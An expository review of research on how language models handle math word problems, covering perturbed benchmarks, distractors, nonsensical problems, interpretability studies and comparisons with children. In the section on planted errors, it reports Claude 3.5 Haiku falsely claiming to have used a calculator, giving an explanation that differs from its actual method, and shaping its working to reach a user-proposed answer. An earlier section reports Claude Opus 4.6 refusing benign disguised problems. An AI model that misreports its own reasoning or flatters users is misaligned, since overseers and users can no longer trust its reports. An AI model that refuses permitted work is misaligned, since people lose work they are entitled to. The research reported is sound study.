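| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The three small models scored 4 to 8 points lower when the problems had new names and numbers. GPT-4o's score barely fell, and o1-mini's rose. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

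Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the variation in scores as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, although the steps stay the same when names and numbers change. But each set has only 100 problems, so chance alone gives a standard error of 2.2 points at 95% accuracy, and more for weaker models. If Gemma2-9B had a 79.1% chance of solving each problem, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The actual standard deviation was 3.0. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a pupil with genuine understanding would not vary like this, but they tested no pupils, and a pupil who averaged 79% would also do better on some sets than on others.

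In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected to the reported drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared the 50 new scores with the score on the original problems as if the original score were exact, but it comes from only 100 problems and has its own error. Phi-3.5-mini's score, for example, dropped by 5.9 points, with a standard error of about 3.3 points, nearly all of it from the original 100 problems. The drop is therefore 1.8 standard errors, slightly less than the two or so that researchers usually look for. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but say they don't think extensive statistical testing would add much to the paper.

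On the original problems, 21 of the 25 models scored towards the upper end of their range on the altered ones. This is weaker evidence of a real drop than 21 independent results would be, because all the models took the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier, nearly every model would do worse on the altered ones. The altered problems do have slightly larger answers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues found that two of the models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. The match with the GSM1k results is better evidence that some of the drop is real. The Phi, Gemma and Mistral families dropped on both tests, and the strongest models barely dropped on either.

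The changes make little difference to newer models. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both*, Kutakh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, 1,000 problems, each in an original and an altered version. When it reasoned in words, it solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions. Two methods that had it write code instead gave slightly lower scores and slightly larger drops.

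Pairing the problems is a better design because it shows which answers changed. In 18 pairs Haiku solved the original but not the altered version, and in 5 pairs it did the reverse. If the changes made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about once in a hundred experiments. But the 1,000 pairs come from only 100 templates, so a single bad template can account for several failures. In one template that Kutakh discusses, Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn, then buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". This could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he has just bought or 40 fewer than the 100 he now has, so the total is either 200 or 240. Haiku solved the original almost every time but missed 2 of the 11 altered versions when it reasoned in words, and 9 of 11 when it wrote code. Perhaps it had seen the original answer, which would have shown which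 reading the writer intended.

Kutakh assumes that the altered problems can't be in any model's training data. That was true in 2024, but Mirzadeh and colleagues put the templates and the generated problems online, so a model trained later may have seen both the original and the altered problems.

Adding conditions to a problem lowered scores more than changing its numbers did. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. A harder version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which brings the price to $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off bills above $10, which brings it to $18. Gemma2-9B's score fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one extra condition and to 41.8% with two.

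Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that scores like these fall faster and faster as conditions are added, and argue that a system that reasoned formally wouldn't behave this way. Their argument has some force for the smaller models, because if every step carried the same risk of error, each extra step would lower the score by less than the one before. But one condition can add several steps, as they acknowledge, and a discount that applies only above a threshold is a new kind of step. The argument also fails for o1-preview, the strongest model they tested, which did slightly better with two extra conditions than with none.

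### Irrelevant facts

In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to GSM8K problems and called the result GSM-IC. In an example reprinted by Strohmaier and colleagues, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, while her mother pays $10 a month in rent. The rent is irrelevant, so Lucy's balance is $76. A version of GPT-3 solved 80% of such problems.

For a set called GSM-NoOp, short for "no operation", Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant statements that are harder to ignore because they are about the things the solver has to count. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count. Both o1-mini and the much weaker Llama3-8B subtracted five and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's score dropped by more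 than 65 points on these problems and even o1-preview's fell to 77.4%, drops too large to be explained by sampling error.

Worked examples did not reliably fix the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed Llama3-8B eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant statement, so it only had to follow the same steps with new numbers. Its score hardly changed. Some models that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a lot with the same help, and Mirzadeh and colleagues do not explain why.

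Some of the statements are less clearly irrelevant than the small kiwis. One problem asks how much more 10 loaves of bread at $9 each cost than 10 muffins at $3 each "if we plan to donate" 3 loaves and 2 muffins. The official answer is $60. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. The word "if" suggests that the donation matters, so a cooperative reader might leave them out too. School problems also rarely include unnecessary facts. A solver who has learned this from thousands of problems will look for a use for every number, and will usually be right.

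People also use numbers they should ignore. Most of the pupils given the captain problem combined its two numbers, though both are irrelevant. This doesn't show that children would lose points on the kiwi problem, let alone as many as the models did. To find out, someone would have to give the same children problems with and without the extra statements, which Mirzadeh and colleagues did not do.

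Newer models ignore many distractors. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) used a language model to add plausible but irrelevant sentences to the same 100 GSM8K problems. The scores below give more weight to problems that the added text changed more.

| Model | Original problems | With irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|
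| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 68.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 72.9% |

Only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the four, did much worse with the distractors. Strohmaier and colleagues report that long descriptions of irrelevant background also lowered its score on another variant of GSM8K, from about 93% to about 80%. Phi-4-mini is a weak solver, but the distractors didn't lower its score, so a model can be weak at arithmetic and still resist distraction.

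These results show that not all language models become much less accurate when a problem includes irrelevant facts. They come from a different test than GSM-NoOp, though, and an extra sentence about something else may be easier to ignore than a remark about the size of the kiwis.

### Deleted questions

In the oldest of these tests, from 2021, Patel and colleagues withheld the question from each problem in the sets MAWPS and ASDiv. AI systems still got 60–80% of the answers right. The team then published SVAMP, a harder set of variations on such problems.

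Readers can sometimes guess a problem's missing question from the rest of the text. In a MAWPS problem that Strohmaier and colleagues reprint, Katie picks 3 tulips and 9 roses for bouquets but uses only 10 of the flowers. Most people could guess that the missing question asks how many flowers were left over, and answer 2. A correct answer to such a problem is therefore poor evidence that a system read the question, and the result reflects the problems as much as the systems. However, a system that gives a number when there is no question has learned to treat every text of this kind as needing a numerical answer.

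Today's models can do better, at least when a problem lacks essential information. Golsefid removed a necessary piece of information from some of the 100 problems, and all four models declined to answer or pointed out the gap in 92–95% of cases. A missing quantity differs slightly from a missing question, but the older systems would presumably have produced a number in both cases.

SVAMP was a demanding test when it came out, and GPT-3 solved 66% of it. However, Strohmaier and colleagues examined 100 SVAMP problems and found nine that made no sense. The answer key still gives a number for these problems, so a model loses points if it objects to them.

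### What a failure can show

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that the drops have a single explanation, which is that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data rather than reason logically. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the models of 2026, notes that people still commonly refer to the paper.

The hypothesis explains some of the results well. Texts that mention a few substandard items often go on to subtract them, so a system that imitates such texts will subtract the five small kiwis. Mirzadeh and colleagues also trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one extra condition. It got slightly better at such problems but worse at problems with two extra conditions, as one would expect if it had learned a format instead of a method. However, these results come from small models, and a training run on one model is weak evidence about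 other models.

Wrong answers are hard to interpret because they can have many causes, most of which have nothing to do with how a model reasons. For example, in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition much harder than GSM8K, and disguised the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. The disguises included reversing the words, mixing in another problem, and writing the letters along a winding path through a grid. They usually told the models how to undo the disguise.

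GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Several models with published weights lost far more, up to about 50% on average. Poor reasoning was not the only cause of failure, though the scores alone would not show this. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or common fragments of words, and part of the loss occurs because scrambling the letters destroys the familiar tokens. On one set of problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the path ran horizontally and 65% when it ran vertically. The mathematics was the same, so the difference must come from reading the grid. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, mainly because it refused to process many of the disguised problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged them as attempts to manipulate it. They also limited the length of each answer and counted unfinished answers as wrong.

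People's mistakes are ambiguous in the same way. Bestgen's students misread comparisons more often when the arithmetic was hard, so a wrong answer to a hard version did not mean that a student always matched keywords. A model might also use a shortcut on one problem and keep track of the situation on the next. A failure shows that the model does not reason reliably about problems of that kind, but it doesn't show that the model never reasons.

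A small drop in accuracy on problems with distractors may not show that a model reasons, even if a large drop is taken as proof that it only matches patterns. Judged by the size of the drop, o4-mini passed the test that o1-mini had failed a few months earlier. But developers have had plenty of time to train their models on such problems, and a model that has practised on thousands of them may have learned to expect a distractor. A psychologist would have the same doubt about a child drilled on trick questions. Both successes and failures are more informative when the solver has not met that kind of change before.

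### Problems that make no sense

Most of these tests alter standard problems. Strohmaier and colleagues instead studied how models handle problematic ones. Their review of 213 studies had found 84 different sets of word problems, but only three studies that used classic problems from research on mathematics education. In 2025, they therefore tested four OpenAI models on 287 problems.

The problems included 100 each from GSM8K and SVAMP, 48 from education research, mostly based on PISA, and 39 classic problems about sense-making, such as the captain's age and Steve's planks. Each model attempted every problem five times, with no worked examples and only an instruction that it was solving a mathematical word problem. The lead author read and classified all 5,740 answers. A second person classified a tenth of them, and agreement between the two was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is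 perfect.

Strohmaier and colleagues sorted the problems into four types:

- **Standard** (213 problems): the solver only has to calculate with the given numbers.
- **Contextual** (27): the solver needs to know something about the world, as with the planks.
- **Weird** (20): the situation is unrealistic but the calculation works. One GSM8K problem asks how many female unicorns live in Scotland.
- **Non-sensical** (27): the problem has no meaningful answer, like the captain's age.

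To be acceptable, an answer to a contextual problem had to take the real situation into account. For a non-sensical problem, a model could decline to answer or change the problem by stating a reasonable assumption. Remarking that something was odd and then calculating anyway was not enough.

| Model | Standard problems | Education research and PISA | SVAMP | Classic sense-making problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
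| GPT-3.5-turbo | 86% | 79.2% | 78.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 84.6% | 93.2% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 99.6% | 92.6% | 71.8% |
| o3 | 100% | 100% | 91.6% | 79.5% |

The first column covers the standard problems from all four sources, and the other columns cover every problem in the set. o3 solved all 213 standard problems on all five attempts. It scored 100% on the PISA problems, on which 15-year-olds averaged 41%. On contextual problems, the share of answers that took account of the real situation rose from 47% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 85% for o3.

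On the non-sensical problems, o3 declined to answer about a third of the time and found a reasonable assumption in another 21% of cases. In 16% it noticed the difficulty but calculated anyway, and in 29% it calculated as if nothing were wrong. (The paper's discussion section gives this last figure as 26%.) All four models, from the oldest to the newest, declined about a third of the time.

The models mostly declined to answer problems like the captain's age, where the question obviously has nothing to do with the numbers. They did worse when the fault was subtle. This probably explains why o3 scored lower than GPT-4o-mini on SVAMP, even though o3 is a much better solver. o3 made no mistakes on standard problems, and any correct calculation on the weird ones counted as right. Most of the 8.4 points it lost must have come from the nine problems that made no sense, unless it miscalculated weird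 problems, which would be surprising. Nobody designed those nine as traps, and they look like ordinary school problems.

All the models failed the same contextual problem on every attempt. A man wants to stretch a rope between two poles 12 metres apart, but has only pieces 1.5 metres long. How many pieces does he need to tie together? Dividing 12 by 1.5 gives 8, but he needs more than that because the knots use up some of the rope, and the exact number depends on how much.

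The samples are small. The standard error for o3's 79.5% on 39 classic problems is about 6.5 points, and five attempts at each problem do not help much, because they add no new problems. So it's hard to be sure that o3 is better than GPT-4.1 at such problems in general, though it is very probably better than GPT-3.5-turbo. Strohmaier and colleagues also did not test any students, so there is no matching human score. They think the models probably still do better than students on problematic problems, and the pupils who calculated the captain's age make that plausible.

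### Do models make sense of problems?

"Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems", by Strohmaier and colleagues, draws the much stronger conclusion stated in its title. The argument rests mainly on how the models work. A model produces its answer one token at a time, by calculating which token is likely to come next. In their view, it therefore goes directly from the text to a solution, without a situation model. They say it is extremely good at this direct translation, so it solves standard problems perfectly but makes mistakes when the situation matters.

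This argument describes how a model outputs its answer, but not everything it computes along the way. Keeping track of who has how much might help a model predict the next number in a solution about milk or marbles. The fact that a model outputs one token at a time doesn't show whether it does this internally.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with Strohmaier and colleagues' own results. GPT-3.5-turbo took account of the real situation in 47% of its answers to contextual problems and o3 in 85%, though both produce text token by token. If that procedure ruled out sense-making, it's not clear where the improvement came from. Strohmaier and colleagues suggest that models use the context only when they can't solve a problem without it. But a problem like Steve's planks does offer an easy calculation that ignores the context, and o3 usually didn't settle for that calculation on problems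 of this type.

However, o3 may have seen the classic problems before. Researchers have discussed the captain's age problem since 1980 and the planks problem since 1994, often giving the correct answers. Strohmaier and colleagues guarded against this risk by rewriting the PISA problems, but they used the classic problems as published. A correct answer to the planks problem might therefore show only that o3 had read about it. If so, 79.5% overstates how well o3 handles problems of this kind, and the low score on SVAMP's accidentally senseless problems may be a better guide. New problematic problems, as unfamiliar as those in GSM1k, would help to settle this.

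The models' mistakes are no easier to interpret than the children's. When a pupil calculates the captain's age, many education researchers attribute this to the rules of the classroom. The models were told that they were solving a mathematical word problem, which implies that a solution exists. In one answer, GPT-4.1 found that Jill had −3 peaches, remarked that this was unusual, and continued "as per the math". A child who wrote that would be a clear example of suspended sense-making. It would be inconsistent to excuse the child but treat the same answer from a model as proof that it can't make sense of anything.

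In Golsefid's experiment, all four models were told to return a numerical answer, which put even more pressure on them to calculate. They still declined or flagged nearly all the problems with missing information. But when a problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged it only 7–8% of the time. The pressure to give a number was the same in both cases, so it can't fully explain why these models so rarely flagged impossible premises. Of the two flaws, only a missing quantity prevents the calculation, which fits the suggestion that models consider the situation mainly when the arithmetic can't be done.

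Phi-4-mini, by far the weakest of the four at ordinary problems, flagged 47% of the impossible premises. This result is puzzling and needs confirmation, since another language model did the marking. o4-mini, which solved 98% of the ordinary problems, did no better on impossible premises than GPT-4o-mini, which solved 89%. Among these models, those with higher scores on school mathematics were not more likely to notice that a problem was impossible. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

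## What goes on inside a model that solves word problems

A correct answer to a word problem doesn't show how the solver reached it. Researchers have to infer a child's method from eye movements and mistakes, but with a language model they can record every number the program computes and change some of them partway through to see how this affects the answer.

### Reading and changing a network's activity

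A language model holds a long list of numbers for each token of the text. It passes these lists through a series of layers, which update them using attention heads and neurons. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, for example from "16 eggs" to the place where the answer will go. Neurons work on one list at a time, and each adds something to the list when the list contains a particular pattern. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token.

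Researchers read this activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact, such as the answer to a sum, from the numbers in one layer. If the probe succeeds on new problems, that layer contains the information, though the model may not use it. To find out what the model uses, researchers change the activity and check how the answer changes. One way to do this is activation patching. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave models the prompt "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with what it had produced for "21 + 17 =". If this makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component matters to the calculation. Researchers can also switch a component off or amplify it.

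These experiments can establish causes, which test scores alone cannot. But their results may not hold for larger models or other domains. Outsiders can run the experiments only on models with published weights, which are seldom the strongest.

### Planning before writing

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) avoided contamination by training small models from scratch only on artificial school math problems. The problems describe, in stilted English, how many bags of various kinds are in the classrooms of different schools. All arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep the sums easy, so the numbers start again at 0 after 22 and 17 + 13 = 7. No solution pattern appeared in both the training and the test problems.

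The models solved 99% of new problems of the kind they had trained on. After training on problems of up to 21 operations, a model could also solve most problems of 28 to 32. The models wrote almost no unnecessary steps. For example, if a problem stated that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asked for Y, they would calculate X and Y but not E, which requires some way of telling that E is irrelevant.

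After a model had read the question but before it began its solution, a probe could identify which quantities the answer required, with an accuracy of about 95% or more on ordinary test problems. The same method worked much less well on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't simply solving the problems itself. In most cases where a model calculated something unnecessary, the probe had already classified that quantity as necessary, which means the mistake was in the model's plan before it started writing.

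The models also kept track of which quantities depended on which others, even when the question didn't require it. The training solutions never called for this, and Ye and colleagues suggest that it may be an early sign of how general abilities arise. They tested no other kind of task, so this remains a conjecture. They also decline to claim that their findings apply directly to large models such as GPT-4.

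These models were not using direct translation, because keywords and numbers alone are not enough to determine which quantities a question requires. But the probes found something closer to a mathematical model than to a situation model. It consists of quantities and relations, and the problems contained little else to represent. Ye and colleagues deliberately left out everyday knowledge, such as the fact that a burning candle gets shorter. The problem about Steve's planks requires that kind of knowledge.

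### Where an irrelevant clause does its damage

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on problems based on GSM8K. In one of these, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. Qu and Gomes propose that the model's 80 layers do the work in four stages:

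1. **Schema abstraction** (complete by layer 22): the names and story details fade, leaving an amount produced, two amounts used and a remainder sold.
2. **Operation planning** (by layer 36): the model settles on the operations, (x − y − z) × u.
3. **Operand binding** (at layer 40): the numbers fill their places, giving (16 − 3 − 4) × 2.
4. **Computation** (by layer 80): the result is 18.

A probe of the model's activity at the position just before the answer could detect words such as "Janet" with 78% accuracy up to layer 22. Its accuracy then fell to 53%, about chance. The numbers became readable at layer 40, and the answer became readable gradually after that.

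A probe can't easily detect a plan, because the same calculation has many equivalent forms. Qu and Gomes therefore used patching. They took pairs of problems that differed by one operation and copied the activity on the question's words from one to the other. Up to layer 22, the model behaved as if it had read the other question. By layer 36, the effect had shrunk to about a fifth, which suggests that the model had already extracted its plan and no longer relied on the question.

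Much of the evidence for the stages comes from problems that the model solved without writing any steps. It solved only 24% of problems this way, compared with 95% when it wrote its steps out, so the account fits best for the problems where the model least needs written steps. The fading of the names may also be weaker evidence of abstraction than it seems. When the model was about to start a written solution, the names faded less and became readable again around layer 40, because the solution would mention them.

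Qu and Gomes then investigated why irrelevant statements cause errors. They wrote distracting clauses, along with harmless ones that contained the same numbers. When the model wrote out its steps, it solved 95% of the original problems, 90% of those with a harmless clause and 78% of those with a distracting one. For problems that it failed only with the distracting clause, they copied in the activity from the harmless version. Copying at layers up to 22 fully restored the correct answer's probability, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. The error therefore arises during planning, not while the model reads the story or calculates. The model plans an operation for a number that should play no part, as when o1-mini subtracted Oliver's five small kiwis.

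The planning depends on a fairly small set of attention heads. Qu and Gomes identified 297 heads in the planning layers that responded to the distracting clause. Of these, 163 pushed the model towards using the irrelevant number and 134 pushed it away. With the 297 heads switched off, the model solved only 2% of the problems it normally got right. It still solved 98% when 297 random heads elsewhere were switched off instead. One of these problems is about a fog bank that takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a 42-mile city. The correct answer is 14 × 398 = 5,572 minutes. The model answered 5,570 with the random heads switched off and 398 with the planning heads switched off.

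Doubling the output of the 134 heads that resist distraction corrected 51% of the failures, while doubling random heads corrected 19%. But doubling the 163 heads that favour the distraction also corrected 33%, so they can't simply be causing distraction. Two smaller models, from Google and Alibaba, went through the same four stages but differed in which group of heads mattered more.

Mirzadeh and colleagues saw such failures as evidence that models imitate reasoning steps instead of reasoning. Qu and Gomes reply that the model follows an orderly process with one weak stage. Both could be right. The model may have learned to plan a use for every number, in which case the experiments have shown that the imitation happens in the planning stage.

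### How a model adds 36 and 59

In the final stage, computation, the model combines many crude rules rather than using the method that schools teach. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of them, were enough for Llama3-8B to do simple arithmetic. Most of these neurons follow one such rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range slightly more likely. Others respond to features such as a number's last digits or its remainder after division. For 226 − 68, many rules each give a small boost to a set of answers, and the model outputs 158 because it belongs to more of these sets than any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor recall memorised answers.

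Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku and published it in 2025 on the company's site, Transformer Circuits Thread. They traced features, which are patterns of activity that each respond to one recognisable thing. For 36 + 59, one set of features gives a rough sum, near 92. Another set responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9, whose sum must end in 5, and together the two sets give 95.

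When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The trace showed no such procedure. According to the researchers, the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition, which it did by imitating explanations in its training text. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used, at least when it answers without writing any steps.

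The model also used its rule for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 when nobody had asked it to add. The rule was active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the rule for one about two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The researchers left open how the model recognised that it needed to add, and the same question arises with word problems.

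Word problems also seem to use the same neurons as bare sums. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) presented the same calculations to three Llama models as sums, one-step word problems and computer code, and found a core set of neurons that was used for all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but not in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful attempt to the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. These neurons produce the answer, so the copied activity probably includes it, which makes the result a little less impressive. Still, it suggests that a model that can do the sum but fails the word problem has gone wrong before the calculation, much like the first-graders who could work out 6 − 2 but not how many fewer marbles John had.

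### Are partial rules a kind of reasoning?

These findings could mean that the models do not reason. Someone who has learned column addition can add any two numbers, whereas a collection of rules about ranges and last digits may work only where the training data supplied enough rules. If models plan their solutions to word problems in the same way, a high score shows that the model has a rule for most of the situations in school problems.

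The other reading is that the smallest parts of any reasoning will always look too simple to count as reasoning. Column addition relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums, which includes "6 and 9 give a final 5". *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) offers some support for this reading by describing separate groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B for the units, tens and hundreds of an answer. A neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and one that responds to even results belonged to the units group. The crude rules may therefore be parts of a digit-by-digit method. The analysis covered only the 20 most relevant neurons per group in each layer, and the paper calls its results preliminary.

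People's reasoning is uneven as well. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 language models on everyday problems about cause and effect. Changing a single word could lead both people and models to make errors, and neither guessing nor inattention fully explained the people's errors. A sceptic who takes such errors as evidence that models don't reason would have to conclude that people often don't reason either.

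Both sides agree on what the parts are but disagree about how far beyond its training a model can generalize when those parts work together, so examining the parts alone won't resolve this. Small models have solved longer problems than any in their training, which supports the more generous view, but only for problems built from the same kinds of sentence.

### Errors planted in the working

The steps a model writes out show some of its process if its answer depends on them. Researchers can test this by changing the steps. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models GSM8K problems with the start of a solution and asked them to finish it. In one version, the partial solution contained a wrong sum. The table shows how often some of the models reached the right answer on 100 problems.

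| Model | Correct start | Start with a wrong sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives half of them away. The written working contained a planted error, 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28, so its answer depended on the written step. Most of the larger models recovered from such errors, which is harder to interpret. They might have ignored the text and calculated the answer internally, or they might have checked the text and corrected it. In at least one case the checking is visible. Given "40 − 7 = 89", Gemini 3 Flash called the figure a typo, wrote 33 and carried on correctly. Its answer still depended on written steps, but they were steps it had written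 itself.

Removing steps did less harm than corrupting them, lowering accuracy by about 2 points on average, although Ministral 3B lost 15. Aravindan and Kejriwal also left the working correct but added that the problem's author believed something absurd, such as 40 + 5 = 4. Most models ignored this. Ministral 8B reinterpreted a simple problem about squats and answered 60 instead of 45, though it didn't adopt the false sum.

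These models were completing someone else's solution, and may use their own steps differently. The Anthropic researchers traced steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote itself and found that only some matched its computation. To find the square root of 0.64, it worked from the square root of 64, as it wrote. Asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the trace suggested that it guessed. In another case, the user proposed an answer and the model tailored its steps to reach it. For ordinary word problems, though, the steps must contribute a lot to the answer, because Llama-3.3-70B's score rises from 24% to 95% when it writes them.

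### The mistakes that children make

If models solve word problems as people do, the same features should make problems hard for both. Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, tested three effects that psychologists have found in children, one for each step of the process:

- **Understanding the text:** children find inconsistent wording, as in the "2 cents less" version of the butter problem, harder than consistent wording.
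- **Planning the solution:** children find comparisons harder than transfers, such as Alice giving Bob 3 apples, even when the sum is the same.
- **Calculating:** children find sums harder when they have to carry or borrow, as in 22 − 3.

The team generated 500 new pairs of problems for each effect, so the models couldn't have memorised them. The two problems in a pair differed only in the feature under test. These are the scores of three models that wrote out their steps:

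| Model | Consistent / inconsistent | Transfer / comparison | No carry / carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 70B Chat | 82.8% / 61.4% | 99.0% / 76.2% | 97.0% / 95.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.2% / 87.8% | 97.0% / 93.0% | 97.8% / 98.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.4% / 72.4% | 99.2% / 91.4% | 99.6% / 99.6% |

Across all models and ways of prompting, inconsistent wording significantly lowered accuracy in 20 of 23 tests. Comparison problems were also harder than transfer problems in most tests, but carrying made a significant difference in only one.

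Opedal and colleagues think the training data is the most likely explanation. In three public sets of word problems, they found 15 consistent comparisons and 3 inconsistent ones, and far more transfers than comparisons. Training on such text would give a model more examples of the forms that people find easy. The scores also fit an alternative explanation, that models and people understand and plan in similar ways but calculate differently. Psychologists partly attribute the carry effect to limited working memory, which may not constrain a model in the same way.

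Later work complicates the result on carrying. Opedal and colleagues used three-digit numbers, which the better models add almost perfectly. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined additions of around 75 digits and found that models do make carrying errors. Some behave as if they had the same small chance of an error at each difficult carry, regardless of how earlier carries went. If that chance were 2%, a model would get through 15 such carries without an error about 74% of the time (0.98<sup>15</sup>). But more carrying doesn't always make a sum harder. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), some sums with a long chain of carries were easier for models than more varied sums with shorter chains.

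The evidence that keywords influence models has held up better. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) reports that the words "more", "less" and "equal" in a question shift models' answers in the corresponding direction even when the quantities stay the same. Writing out steps reduced this effect, but in Opedal and colleagues' tests it often widened the gap between consistent and inconsistent wording. Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers as students. According to *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), when a 72-billion-parameter model got a multiple-choice question wrong, it picked the wrong answer students chose most often 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three wrong answers. A model 144 times smaller did so 52% of the time. These shared errors could come from a shared process, or from wrong answers that are tempting for many different reasons.

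Opedal and colleagues suggest separating imitation from human-like processing by looking for biases that children have and adults have outgrown. Adults wrote most of the training text, so a model would have few examples of such a bias to copy.

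## Whether those who do well at mathematics do well at other things

People who treat a model's mathematics score as a sign of general ability want to know whether a model that is better at mathematics will also be better at law, medicine or programming, and often don't mind how it got its answers. Psychologists have asked the same question about people for more than a century, and have far more data.

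The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, *r*. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. If scores follow a bell curve, whichever of two randomly chosen people scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. That probability is 50% for a correlation of 0, 67% for 0.5 and 86% for 0.9.

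### Pupils' other abilities

*Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of such correlations. It takes over 47,000 correlations from the technical manuals of 122 standardised test batteries, the kind school psychologists use, and averages those between each mathematical skill and each mental ability. The last column applies the formula above to these averages.

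| Ability | Average correlation with mathematics | Chance that the better of two people at mathematics is also better at this |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems that depend little on learned knowledge) | 0.52 | 67% |
| Vocabulary and general knowledge | 0.43 | 64% |
| Working memory (holding and using information for a short time) | 0.40 | 63% |
| Visual processing | 0.30 | 60% |

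Fluid reasoning has the highest average correlation with mathematics, but some of its tests, such as continuing a series of numbers, are nearly mathematics tests themselves. Without those tests, the average is about 0.47. General knowledge (0.57) and vocabulary (0.56) correlate slightly more strongly with mathematical problem solving than deductive reasoning does (0.52). A child's score on such problems therefore indicates the child's knowledge at least as well as it indicates the child's reasoning ability.

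Other reviews find weaker links. Ji and Guo (2023), in *The association between working memory and mathematical problem solving*, combined 130 studies of nearly 44,000 students and found an average correlation of 0.28. It was 0.31 for word problems and 0.26 for problems without a story. Part of the gap between 0.28 and the 0.40 in the table may exist because some tests have more random error than others, which lowers their correlations with other measures.

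*Concurrent predictors of mathematics achievement for 9-year-old children with Williams syndrome* (Guimaraes and Mervis, 2024) summarises three more reviews by Peng and colleagues. Fluid reasoning and language were both more strongly related to word problems than to calculation. But working memory and fluid reasoning accounted for 48–67% of the relation between language and word problems, so much of the apparent benefit of good language may come from abilities that help with both.

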